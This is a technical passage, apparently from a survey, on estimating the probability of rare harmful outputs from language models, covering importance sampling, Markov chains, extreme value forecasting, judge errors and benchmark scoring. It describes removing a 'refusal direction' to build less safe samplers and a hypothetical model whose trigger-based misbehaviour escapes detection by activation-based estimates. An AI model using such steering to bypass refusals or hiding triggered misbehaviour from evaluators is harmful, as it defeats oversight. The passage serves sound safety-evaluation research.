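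Outside evidence for heavy tails is mixed. *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 networks and found that a Student-t usually fitted the activations better than a Gaussian. Among the language models, the average ν ranged from 1.7 for Mistral-7B to 7.8 for ALBERT. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the activations it studied as approximately Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. The two findings may be compatible, because a histogram that combines coordinates of very different sizes looks heavy-tailed even if each coordinate is Gaussian. Whitening removes these differences, so neither result shows how heavy the tails of whitened activations are.

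Under the independent Student-t distribution, points equally far from the origin can also have different densities, so the design point, which is the shortest failing vector, may not be the most likely one. With ν = 5, a point five units out along one axis has 8.5 times the density of a point equally far out on the diagonal between two axes. The directions of the axes are also partly arbitrary, because many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, and they produce whitened coordinates that differ by a rotation. Rotation changes the joint distribution of independent Student-t coordinates, unlike that of a standard Gaussian, so the estimate can depend on which A the programmer picked.

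A multivariate Student-t avoids both problems. Its density depends only on distance from the origin, and its coordinates are uncorrelated but tend to be extreme together. Engineers already use the first-order method with distributions of this kind, according to *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*. When Parulekar and Liu tried the Student-t on the same 12 hexadecimal targets, the one severe underestimate disappeared, which is promising but rests on a single target.

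GA-AMLS assumes more independence than QLD. QLD takes each b intact from a real input, which preserves the dependence among its coordinates, and ignores only the dependence between a and b. GA-AMLS ignores the dependence among all 512 coordinates. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and they attribute the severe underestimates more to the assumed distribution than to the random walk. Within a level, the walk's scores became nearly unrelated to earlier ones after a few dozen steps, far fewer than the 900 available.

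### Activations that no input produces

A language model has finitely many inputs of a given length, so those inputs can produce only finitely many activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, describe the gaps between these activations as holes. They prove that activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, almost surely moves them into a hole, where no prompt could have put them. In tests on three language models, they found no prompts that matched the steered activations.

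The model can't produce activations in most of the 512-dimensional space. There are at most about 2⁴⁰⁴ inputs of 26 tokens, but 512 coordinates allow 2⁵¹² combinations of plus and minus signs. The distribution in GA-AMLS makes all these combinations equally likely, so a random draw has less than one chance in 10³² of sharing its signs with any activation that the model can produce.

The estimates can still be useful if the assumed distribution gives the failure region about the right probability. For example, the number of heads in 100 coin tosses is always a whole number, but a Gaussian still approximates its distribution well. The same example shows that errors are likely in the far tail. For 80 or more heads, the Gaussian estimate is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, about three times the true value. For 101 or more heads, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, although the event is impossible.

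GA-AMLS can likewise return a positive probability for a token that the model never outputs. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because every target in it occurred at least a few times in the reference sample. Unlike the method of Webb and colleagues, GA-AMLS doesn't provide a failing input with each positive estimate. Parulekar and Liu call the gap between activations and inputs a fundamental limitation and recommend combining their estimates with tests on real inputs.

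### What ordinary activations cannot reveal

Activation space restores some of the geometry that engineers use. The failure region has a known shape and a single nearest point, and small steps can improve the score. The methods assume a relation between distance and probability, which they base on 65,536 ordinary activations. This can be enough when a rare output results from an unusually strong combination of common influences. Parulekar and Liu's results suggest that many of the benchmark's targets arise this way, at least in transformers with one to four layers. Nobody has tested GA-AMLS on larger models, where the activations have more coordinates and may be distributed differently.

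Two models could be identical except that one responds to an all-or-nothing trigger, such as the three-token phrase with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the other ignores it. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not contain the phrase, so both models will produce the same activations on the sample. Their output weights are also the same, so QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS will give both models the same estimate, up to random variation between runs, even if one of them never outputs the target. Hilton's model that misbehaves only in 2032 could have a trigger of this kind, in which case its ordinary activations would not reveal the misbehavior.

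## What is random, and what counts as failure, in a language model?

An engineering benchmark specifies a distribution for the inputs and a function g whose sign determines whether the structure fails, so everyone who works on it is estimating the same failure probability. "The probability that a language model gives a harmful answer" could refer to more than one number, because it doesn't specify what is random or who decides that an answer is harmful.

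### Three different probabilities

ITGIS, QLD and the other methods tested on single tokens all deal with random inputs and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. ARC describes this as sampling at temperature 0. The probability they estimate is

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

A reference probability takes one run of the model for each random input.

A chatbot's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. Write c for the prompt, y for a complete answer, and h(y) for a function that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of the prompt is

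Q(c) = Σ p(y|c) · h(y), taken over all possible answers y.

Plain sampling needs about 100/Q(c) answers to estimate Q(c) within 10%, and the model has to run once for every token of every answer. The estimate applies only to the prompt used.

In deployment, the prompts vary too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three measures of risk for n queries c₁, …, c_n from the same population:

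- The worst-query risk is the largest of the failure rates, max Q(c_i).
- The behaviour frequency is P(Q(c) > τ), the share of queries whose failure rate exceeds a threshold τ.
- The aggregate risk is 1 − Π(1 − Q(c_i)), the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once.

The aggregate risk depends on the average failure rate in the population, which testers can estimate from one answer to each of many queries. The other two measures depend on the failure rates of individual queries. With 100,000 queries and 10,000 answers to each, a direct reference would require a billion answers and still be inaccurate for failure rates much below 10⁻³.

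Two hypothetical models show how much these quantities can differ. Model A gives a harmful answer to each query with probability 10⁻⁴. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000 and never to the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of a harmful answer in 10,000 queries | 63% | 63% |
| Failure rate of a typical query | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
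| Share of queries with a failure rate above 50% | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure probability at temperature 0 | probably 0 | 10⁻⁴ |

A test at temperature 0 would probably miss model A's problem no matter how many queries it used, and repeated sampling from a few prompts would miss model B's.

The probability of failure also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose an answer turns harmful only if the model picks a certain token, which has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probability falls to 10⁻⁶, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 0.03. The main experiments on repeated answers used temperature 1, so their results don't directly apply to a product with other settings.

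### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens:

p(y|c) = p(y₁|c) · p(y₂|c, y₁) · … · p(y_L|c, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The model already computes these factors, so anyone with access to its output probabilities can get p(y|c) exactly. This makes importance sampling straightforward. The tester draws answers from a less safe model with distribution q and weights each harmful one by p(y|c)/q(y|c).

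Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by activation steering. They average the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, take the difference between the averages, and remove part of this "refusal direction" from the activations while the model writes. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers, but also makes the answers less typical of the original model and their weights more variable. The differences multiply across tokens, so a 10% difference per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 100-token answer by a factor of almost 14,000.

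Two adjustments help prevent extreme weights. The tester can have the steered model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest, so that the later tokens don't affect the weight. The tester can also mix the two models' probabilities for each token, so that every answer the original model can give remains possible. The researchers chose the settings by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, then applied them to every query.

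They tested this on five models with between one and about 14 billion parameters, using the same 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They had already sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, and they compared the harmful share of those with an estimate from 1,000 steered answers. Most of the estimates agreed well. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers with steering, and they could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 queries each, and it helped most where these were rare.

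The reference is unreliable for rare failures, where the estimates matter most. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a rate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about half to nearly twice that value. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful answer among their 10,000 ordinary ones. A request with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison. If it stays, its reference is at least 10⁻⁴, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

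Some published estimates are far too low to check against the reference. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², while for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The second estimate is easy to verify with a few thousand answers or more, but verifying the first to within 10% would take about 20 trillion. The first estimate may be so low only because the steered model missed the most likely harmful answers.

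Yang and colleagues point out that this approach needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to get, to build the steering direction and choose the settings. Their method changes the model's weights instead. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the copy then serves as q. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. These events are much rarer than those in Angell's comparison, but much simpler than a harmful answer.

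### Rare completions from a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues use no second model. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros to continue for 100 tokens. One of the quantities they measured was the automated readability index,

4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

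A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and a score of 14 to a university student. A high score therefore counts as unwanted behaviour in this model.

Their Markov chain starts from one completion. At each step it cuts the text at a random place, writes a new ending, and decides whether to keep the result. If the model itself writes the ending and the length stays the same, the model's probabilities cancel, and the chain accepts the new text with probability

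min(1, exp(k · (new score − old score))),

where k sets the strength of the preference for high scores. With k = 0.5, the chain always accepts a higher score, and it accepts a score two points lower 37% of the time. The researchers raised k from 0.1 to 1 in ten stages of 40,000 steps. They ran similar chains towards low scores, and combined everything with 200,000 ordinary completions using a reweighting method from molecular simulation.

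For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million ordinary completions, using a similar number of tokens (more than 400 million). The chains reached scores that ordinary sampling never produced, with estimated densities several orders of magnitude lower. But some tail estimates differed by nearly their own size from those produced by chains half as long. The researchers conclude that these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

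No independent evidence confirms the far-tail estimates, since the ordinary sample has no completions there. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none of them. They attribute this to the method's small steps, because a chain that rewrites one text at a time has difficulty reaching failing texts that don't resemble the current one. Their own method competes with this one, but random walks in engineering have the same problem with separate failure regions.

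### Extrapolating between two models

Testers can also avoid weights altogether. Pernice and Aranguri, in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), take a model and a less safe version of it and blend their logits at every token:

z_α = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_unsafe.

At α = 1, the blended model is the original model. The testers measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1. For example, if compliance is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line predicts 10⁻⁵ for the original model. With 100 answers at each α, the testers can hardly measure rates below 1%, so they extrapolate the rates beyond α = 0.7.

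The experiments tested Qwen 3 4B, and a version with its refusal direction removed, on harmful requests from the 200 in the HarmBench collection. The researchers selected requests that got no compliant answers from the model in 100 attempts. They then tried to identify which of these would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts. The new method did this as well as plain sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

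This figure isn't comparable to Angell's savings, because it measures how well the method ranks requests, and the ranking would be just as good if every estimate were 100 times too high. The post also reports that the method beat importance sampling, but its importance sampler drew whole answers from the unsafe model, without the partial steering, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to stabilise the weights. The post acknowledges that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere, whereas importance sampling doesn't depend on such a line.

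### From a small set of queries to deployment

Jones and colleagues extrapolate over queries instead. They want to predict the worst of, say, 90,000 queries from an evaluation with 900. They convert each query's failure rate into a score

ψ = −log(−log Q(c)),

and rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

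Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the worst query's failure rate by a constant. For example, if the worst query in 100 typically has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for the worst query is then about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) in 100,000.

The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude,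 a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

These experiments needed Q(c) for a huge number of queries. In most of them, the researchers replaced it with the exact probability of one fixed sentence that contains the dangerous information, which takes a single pass through the model. That probability excludes every other way of giving the same information. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 sampled answers to each, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a specific keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with so few answers per query, the test covered only fairly common failures.

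The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Even then, a small evaluation may miss an important type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that the method tends to overestimate the risk when the tail is well behaved, which fits the 34% above. It can badly underestimate the risk if the failures come from a rare group of queries. If one query in 20,000 triggers a failure, an evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none, while 90,000 queries have a 99% chance of containing at least one. When the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from harmless queries and contain no information about the trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum also found, in a large collection of real conversations, that the shape of the tail varied widely with the score they measured.

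Angell and colleagues link their work to this problem by using importance sampling to estimate Q(c) for harmful answers in general. They used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 rewordings of their requests to predict the chance that the highest Q(c) among n other rewordings would exceed a threshold. The predictions were reliable, but the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. Requests on new topics would be a harder test.

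### How much of the engineering format fits

The quantities differ in how much they share with an engineering benchmark.

| | Random inputs | Repeated answers to one prompt | Queries in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | chosen by the tester | given exactly by the model | known only from a sample |
| Exact probability of a single outcome | yes, if D has a formula | yes | not for the queries |
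| Score to guide the method | logit margin | a judge's score, activations or a trained substitute | failure rates of the queries |
| Reference by plain sampling | one run per input | one full answer per sample | many answers to many queries, except for aggregate risk |

Importance sampling and splitting suit the first two columns, where testers can draw as many samples as they like from a known distribution. In deployment, the main uncertainty is often about the distribution itself, and a more efficient sampler can't remove that uncertainty.

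With repeated answers, each failing answer has a positive probability that the model can compute exactly. The sum of the probabilities of different failing answers is a guaranteed lower limit on Q(c). This is an advantage over the engineering problem, where the density of the inputs is known but a single point has probability zero, so one failing point sets no lower limit on the failure probability. If the output is short, the sum can include every failing answer and so equal Q(c). In another experiment, for example, Jones and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and could read the probability of the unwanted choice directly from the model.

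For long answers, the limit is correct but useless. If the tokens of a 100-token answer have a typical probability of 0.3, the answer has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, and no practical list of such answers will have a total probability near 10⁻⁶. The exact probabilities are then useful mainly as importance weights.

### When the judge is wrong

In a textbook benchmark, g is a formula that identifies failure without error. Checking whether a model's output is "tree" is just as reliable. But researchers usually use another language model, the judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful, and it may misclassify answers more often than the model under test produces harmful ones.

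Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse this for harmful posts on Pinterest. Let r be the share of harmful items that the judge catches and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is Q, the judge will flag a share of

r · Q + f · (1 − Q).

When Q is small, false alarms affect the estimate far more than missed failures do. With r = 0.9, missed failures lower the estimate by at most 10%, while false alarms add f to it no matter how small Q is.

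If a model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, 100 of its 100 million answers are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 90 of them and has a false positive rate of 10⁻⁴, which would be excellent for a judge. It also flags about 10,000 harmless answers. The measured failure rate is then 1.009 × 10⁻⁴, about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is harmful. If the model never gave a harmful answer, the measured rate would be almost the same, at 10⁻⁴.

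In principle, one can correct for this by solving the equation for Q:

Q = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers can estimate r and f from a set of correctly labeled answers. In the example, however, they would need to know f extremely precisely. If they believe f is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, the corrected estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 12 times too high. If they believe it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate is negative. Even if they knew f exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 by chance, which is more than the 90 real failures the judge caught. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 12 billion answers, compared with 100 million for a perfect judge.

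Published error rates are much higher than 10⁻⁴. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, and the benchmark's documentation warns against treating its unsafe rates as precise. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges with human labels, and the lowest false positive rate on one of its two datasets was 5.8%. Many answers in these tests are hard to classify, and a judge should do far better on a plain refusal. But showing that f is below 10⁻⁷ would require tens of millions of labelled answers. If a judge makes no mistakes on 3,000 safe answers, f could still be as high as 0.1%.

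The choice of judge can also change the result. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million answers from a Qwen model. One labeled 4.4% of them unsafe and the other 0.3%, and only 0.12% were labeled unsafe by both. On the 20 hardest prompts, false alarms made up about 1.4% of the answers and nearly all of the apparent failures. The false positive rate therefore depends on the prompt, so a single correction won't work for all prompts.

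Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can be wrong, and their results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the judge's false-alarm rate f were 10⁻⁴, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 for 63% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B, the safest model they tested, had at least one for only 17.9%. If f is the same for all models and requests, it can therefore be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. False alarms at that rate can't alone explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they could easily hide a failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

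A more efficient sampler doesn't solve these problems, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer. If the reference value comes from the same judge, the estimate will match it even when both are wrong. A search guided by the judge's score may even favor answers that the judge gets wrong. Something similar happened in Dorman's experiment, although the readability index has an exact formula. Some of the completions with extreme scores were nonsense that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the formula treats as a very long word and therefore scores as difficult reading.

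Changing the definition of failure can also invalidate a sampler tuned to the old one, because the sampler may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure. Liu and colleagues note that their splitting method can reuse its samples for a new definition and remain correct on average, because all its text comes from the original model.

The most practical remedy is for people to check the flagged answers. In the example with 100 million answers, they would read about 10,090 and keep the 90 that are harmful. The resulting estimate would be 10% too low, with a random error of about 11%. This takes far less work than measuring f precisely enough for the correction. With importance sampling, there may be only a few hundred flagged answers to read, and those with the largest weights matter most. When their measured rate rises unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send the flagged posts that most influence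 the estimate to human experts before accepting the change as real.

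## How should estimates be scored when the true value is itself uncertain?

Even with an agreed definition of failure, a benchmark needs a reference probability, a measure of error and a measure of the computation used. Engineers have conventions for all three, but some don't suit language models.

### How engineers compare methods

Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 methods that estimate a failure probability from very few runs of a structural model. Each method fits a surrogate, a fast-to-compute approximation of g, to the inputs already tested and uses it to choose the next input to test. The researchers created the methods by combining several surrogates, sampling methods, rules for choosing inputs and rules for stopping.

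The 20 test problems have between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities between 3% and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Most have a formula for the limit-state function g, and two use a finite-element model of a transmission tower. For 16 of the problems, the reference value comes from plain sampling, continued until the relative standard error was 1%, which takes about 10,000 failures. For the four rarest, it comes from subset simulation with many more samples than usual, because plain sampling would have needed 76 billion evaluations for the rarest problem. Many of the 39 methods also used subset simulation, so if it missed a failure region, that region could be missing from both the estimate and the reference.

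Each method solved each problem 15 times (10 times for the problem with 100 inputs), and all methods used the same random seeds. The researchers measured the error as

|β̂ − β| / β,

where β̂ and β are the reliability indices for the estimated and the reference probability. They measured cost as the number of evaluations of g. When they ranked methods by cost, they put every run with an error above 5% in last place, so that no method could win by stopping too early. A third score multiplied the error by the cost.

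No method was best on every problem, and which one ranked first overall depended on the score. The method that used the least computation stopped once its estimate had settled, while the most accurate one also required its surrogate's uncertainty to be fairly low.

### What an error in β hides

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a reliability index β of 4.75, and 10⁻⁷ to a β of 5.20. The probabilities differ by a factor of ten, but the indices differ by only 9%. A chatbot that receives 2.5 billion messages a day would produce 2,500 failures a day at the first probability and 250 at the second.

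For large β, the failure probability falls roughly like exp(−β²/2). A small relative error r in β therefore changes the probability by a factor of about exp(rβ²), which grows quickly as failures get rarer. The next table shows which estimates pass the engineers' 5% test.

| True probability | β | Lowest passing estimate | Highest passing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻² |
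| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

When estimates are scored by their error in the reliability index β, one that is six times too high passes if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, while one that is 40% too high fails if it is 10⁻². In engineering, β also represents a distance, but for token sequences it is only another way to write the probability. A benchmark for token sequences can therefore compare the probabilities directly without losing information.

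### A loss that depends on the ratio

The usual squared error won't do for this comparison. It gives a tenfold overestimate of 10⁻⁷ less weight than a 10% error on 10⁻⁵, so the most common targets would decide the result. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the reference probability p and the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. A tenfold overestimate has a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, and a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 3.6 and 94, respectively. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

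Wu and Hilton also chose the Itakura–Saito loss because it is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect the best score when they honestly report the mean of their beliefs. Suppose a tester thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The Itakura–Saito loss is lowest on average for an estimate of 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, the mean, which is also the right number for predicting how many failures to expect. The squared error of the logarithm is lowest on average for 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of that. Wu and Hilton's ranking was much the same under both losses.

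The Itakura–Saito loss favours methods that err on the high side. If a method's errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on the right answer with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, its average loss is 13.2. Multiplying all its estimates by 14 would reduce the loss to 2.7, although the typical estimate would then be 14 times too high. Finance researchers call this loss QLIKE and use it to score forecasts of how much share prices will vary. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) warns that its rankings favour forecasts that are too high.

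### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate p̂ by

a · p̂ᶜ + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted a separate curve for each method and input distribution. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number. To score a target, they used a curve fitted only to the other targets, so that no target's own reference value could influence its corrected estimate.

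Parulekar and Liu object that the fit still uses the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester who needs these methods doesn't have those probabilities. The fit can also hide serious errors. If a method's estimates were all exactly 100 times too high, the fit would set a to 0.01 and the method would get a perfect score.

The corrected score is still useful because it measures how well a method distinguishes rare outputs from very rare ones. But it doesn't show whether the estimates are usable without correction. A tester could fit the curve to common outputs, whose probabilities are easy to measure, and apply it to the rare ones. This would probably correct QLD's estimates too little, because QLD overestimates more as the target gets rarer.

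### A loss with an adjustable penalty

Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power Bregman loss, which needs no correction of the estimates:

loss = p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = p̂.

The user chooses three constants, α, γ and ε. A higher α increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. A positive γ gives rarer targets more weight. With γ = 1, the same relative error counts 10,000 times as much at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. A small ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

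When ε and γ are zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric, and overestimating or underestimating by a factor of m gives a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 | 40.5 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.62 | 0.49 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 | 4,900 |

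Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. At α = 3, though, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate at half the true value. A method that assigned every output a probability of 1 would therefore score better than one whose estimates were all a third of the true value.

The choice of ε determines the loss for a zero estimate, which is about the same as the loss for an estimate equal to ε without the shift. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for their symmetric comparison, so the loss for a zero is about 30 when the target is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. The shift also reduces the loss for large underestimates of rare targets. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the loss is 26 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and 59 for one 1,000 times too high, although the loss is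 supposed to be symmetric.

### How the ranking reverses

The lead of GA-AMLS under the symmetric loss, narrow on the 2-layer model, didn't depend on ε, which Parulekar and Liu varied over four orders of magnitude. But at α = 2, with a smaller ε, QLD came first on every model:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
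| ITGIS | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Both comparisons use the same estimates, but at α = 2 QLD's overestimates receive small penalties and GA-AMLS's occasional severe underestimates receive very large ones.

These averages can depend on very few targets. About 98% of QLD's loss on the 4-layer model comes from the hexadecimal inputs, which have only 135 targets. A single zero estimate for a target with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough to produce nearly all of that loss. The near tie on the 2-layer model under the symmetric loss also comes from the hexadecimal inputs. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52.

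Large errors dominate the average loss so much that always guessing 10⁻⁷ would beat all four methods. All the targets lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so this guess would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its symmetric loss would never exceed 16.2. The lowest average loss that any of the methods achieved on any model was 17.3. The constant guess relies on knowing the range in advance, and it can't distinguish one target from another. Wu and Hilton's corrected scores show that the methods can, but without a correction the methods' worst errors outweigh this advantage. Wu and Hilton included a constant guess among their baselines, but Parulekar and Liu didn't.

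In engineering, Moustapha and colleagues limited the influence of a few very poor results by reporting how often each method came within a certain factor of the best result for a problem. A language model benchmark could likewise report the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference, alongside the average loss.

### How noisy the reference values are

The reference probabilities for language models are much less accurate than those in engineering. They are estimated from 4.3 billion random inputs, and even that many produce few hits for the rarest targets.

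| True probability | Expected hits | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

Only targets above 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ meet the engineers' 1% standard. Meeting it at 10⁻⁹ would require a sample about 2,300 times as large.

Finance researchers have studied how such noise affects rankings, because they can never observe the true variance of a share's daily return. They often use the squared return instead, which is right on average but extremely noisy. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calls a loss robust if replacing the true value with an unbiased, noisy one doesn't change which of two forecasts has the lower expected loss. The squared error of the logarithm is not robust. If returns are Gaussian and the squared return replaces the true variance, the forecast with the lowest expected loss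 is about 28% of the true variance.

The Itakura–Saito loss is robust, and the reason is simple. For two estimates p̂₁ and p̂₂, the difference between their losses is

p · (1/p̂₁ − 1/p̂₂) + ln(p̂₁/p̂₂).

The reference p appears only once, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on it, so errors in p cancel on average if p is not systematically too high or too low. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that the robust losses are exactly the Bregman losses, a family that includes this one. They also show that even with a robust loss, noise makes it harder to tell two methods apart.

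The integral in Parulekar and Liu's loss also belongs to this family, but they multiply it by p^(α−2−γ), which also contains the noisy reference. This factor is constant when α = 2 and γ = 0. It varies in the symmetric version, which therefore loses the protection against noise in the reference. The effect is small here. For a target at 10⁻⁹, the symmetric loss would be lowest on average for an estimate about 11% below the true value.

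The way the benchmark selects its targets causes a larger error. A token needs a reference of at least 10⁻⁹ to qualify, which means at least five hits. A token with a true probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ gets that many only 43% of the time, and when it does, its reference is on average 45% too high. Even rarer tokens can also qualify by luck. No loss can correct for this, because the references are no longer right on average. The organisers could avoid the problem by choosing the targets with one half of the sample and computing their references with the other.

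Choosing a robust loss doesn't settle which method is best. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two robust losses can produce completely contradictory rankings. The reversal between QLD and GA-AMLS may therefore come from how heavily each loss penalizes underestimates rather than from noise.

### What happened without the noisiest targets

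Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without targets with fewer than 20 hits, and again without those with fewer than 50. GA-AMLS then no longer consistently beat QLD under the symmetric loss, especially on the 2-layer model. Their results by number of hits show why. The losses are symmetric, and the second column gives the approximate reference error at the lower end of each group.

| Hits in the reference sample | Reference error | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers |
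|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 45% | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
| 20 to 49 | 22% | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| 50 to 199 | 14% | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 7% | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 2% | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |

GA-AMLS's lead does not seem to come from noise in the references. A lead produced by noise should disappear as soon as the references become fairly accurate, but this one persists up to 2,000 hits and reverses only for the most common targets. Filtering changed the ranking mostly because it removed the rare targets, on which GA-AMLS does best. When Parulekar and Liu gave rarer targets more weight, GA-AMLS stayed ahead even after filtering.

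The noise in the reference values is also small compared with the methods' errors. For a target at 10⁻⁹, this noise would give even a perfect estimate an average symmetric loss of about 0.15, while GA-AMLS averaged 18 or more in the rarest group. Better references would matter far more if the methods' estimates were typically within a factor of two of the true value.

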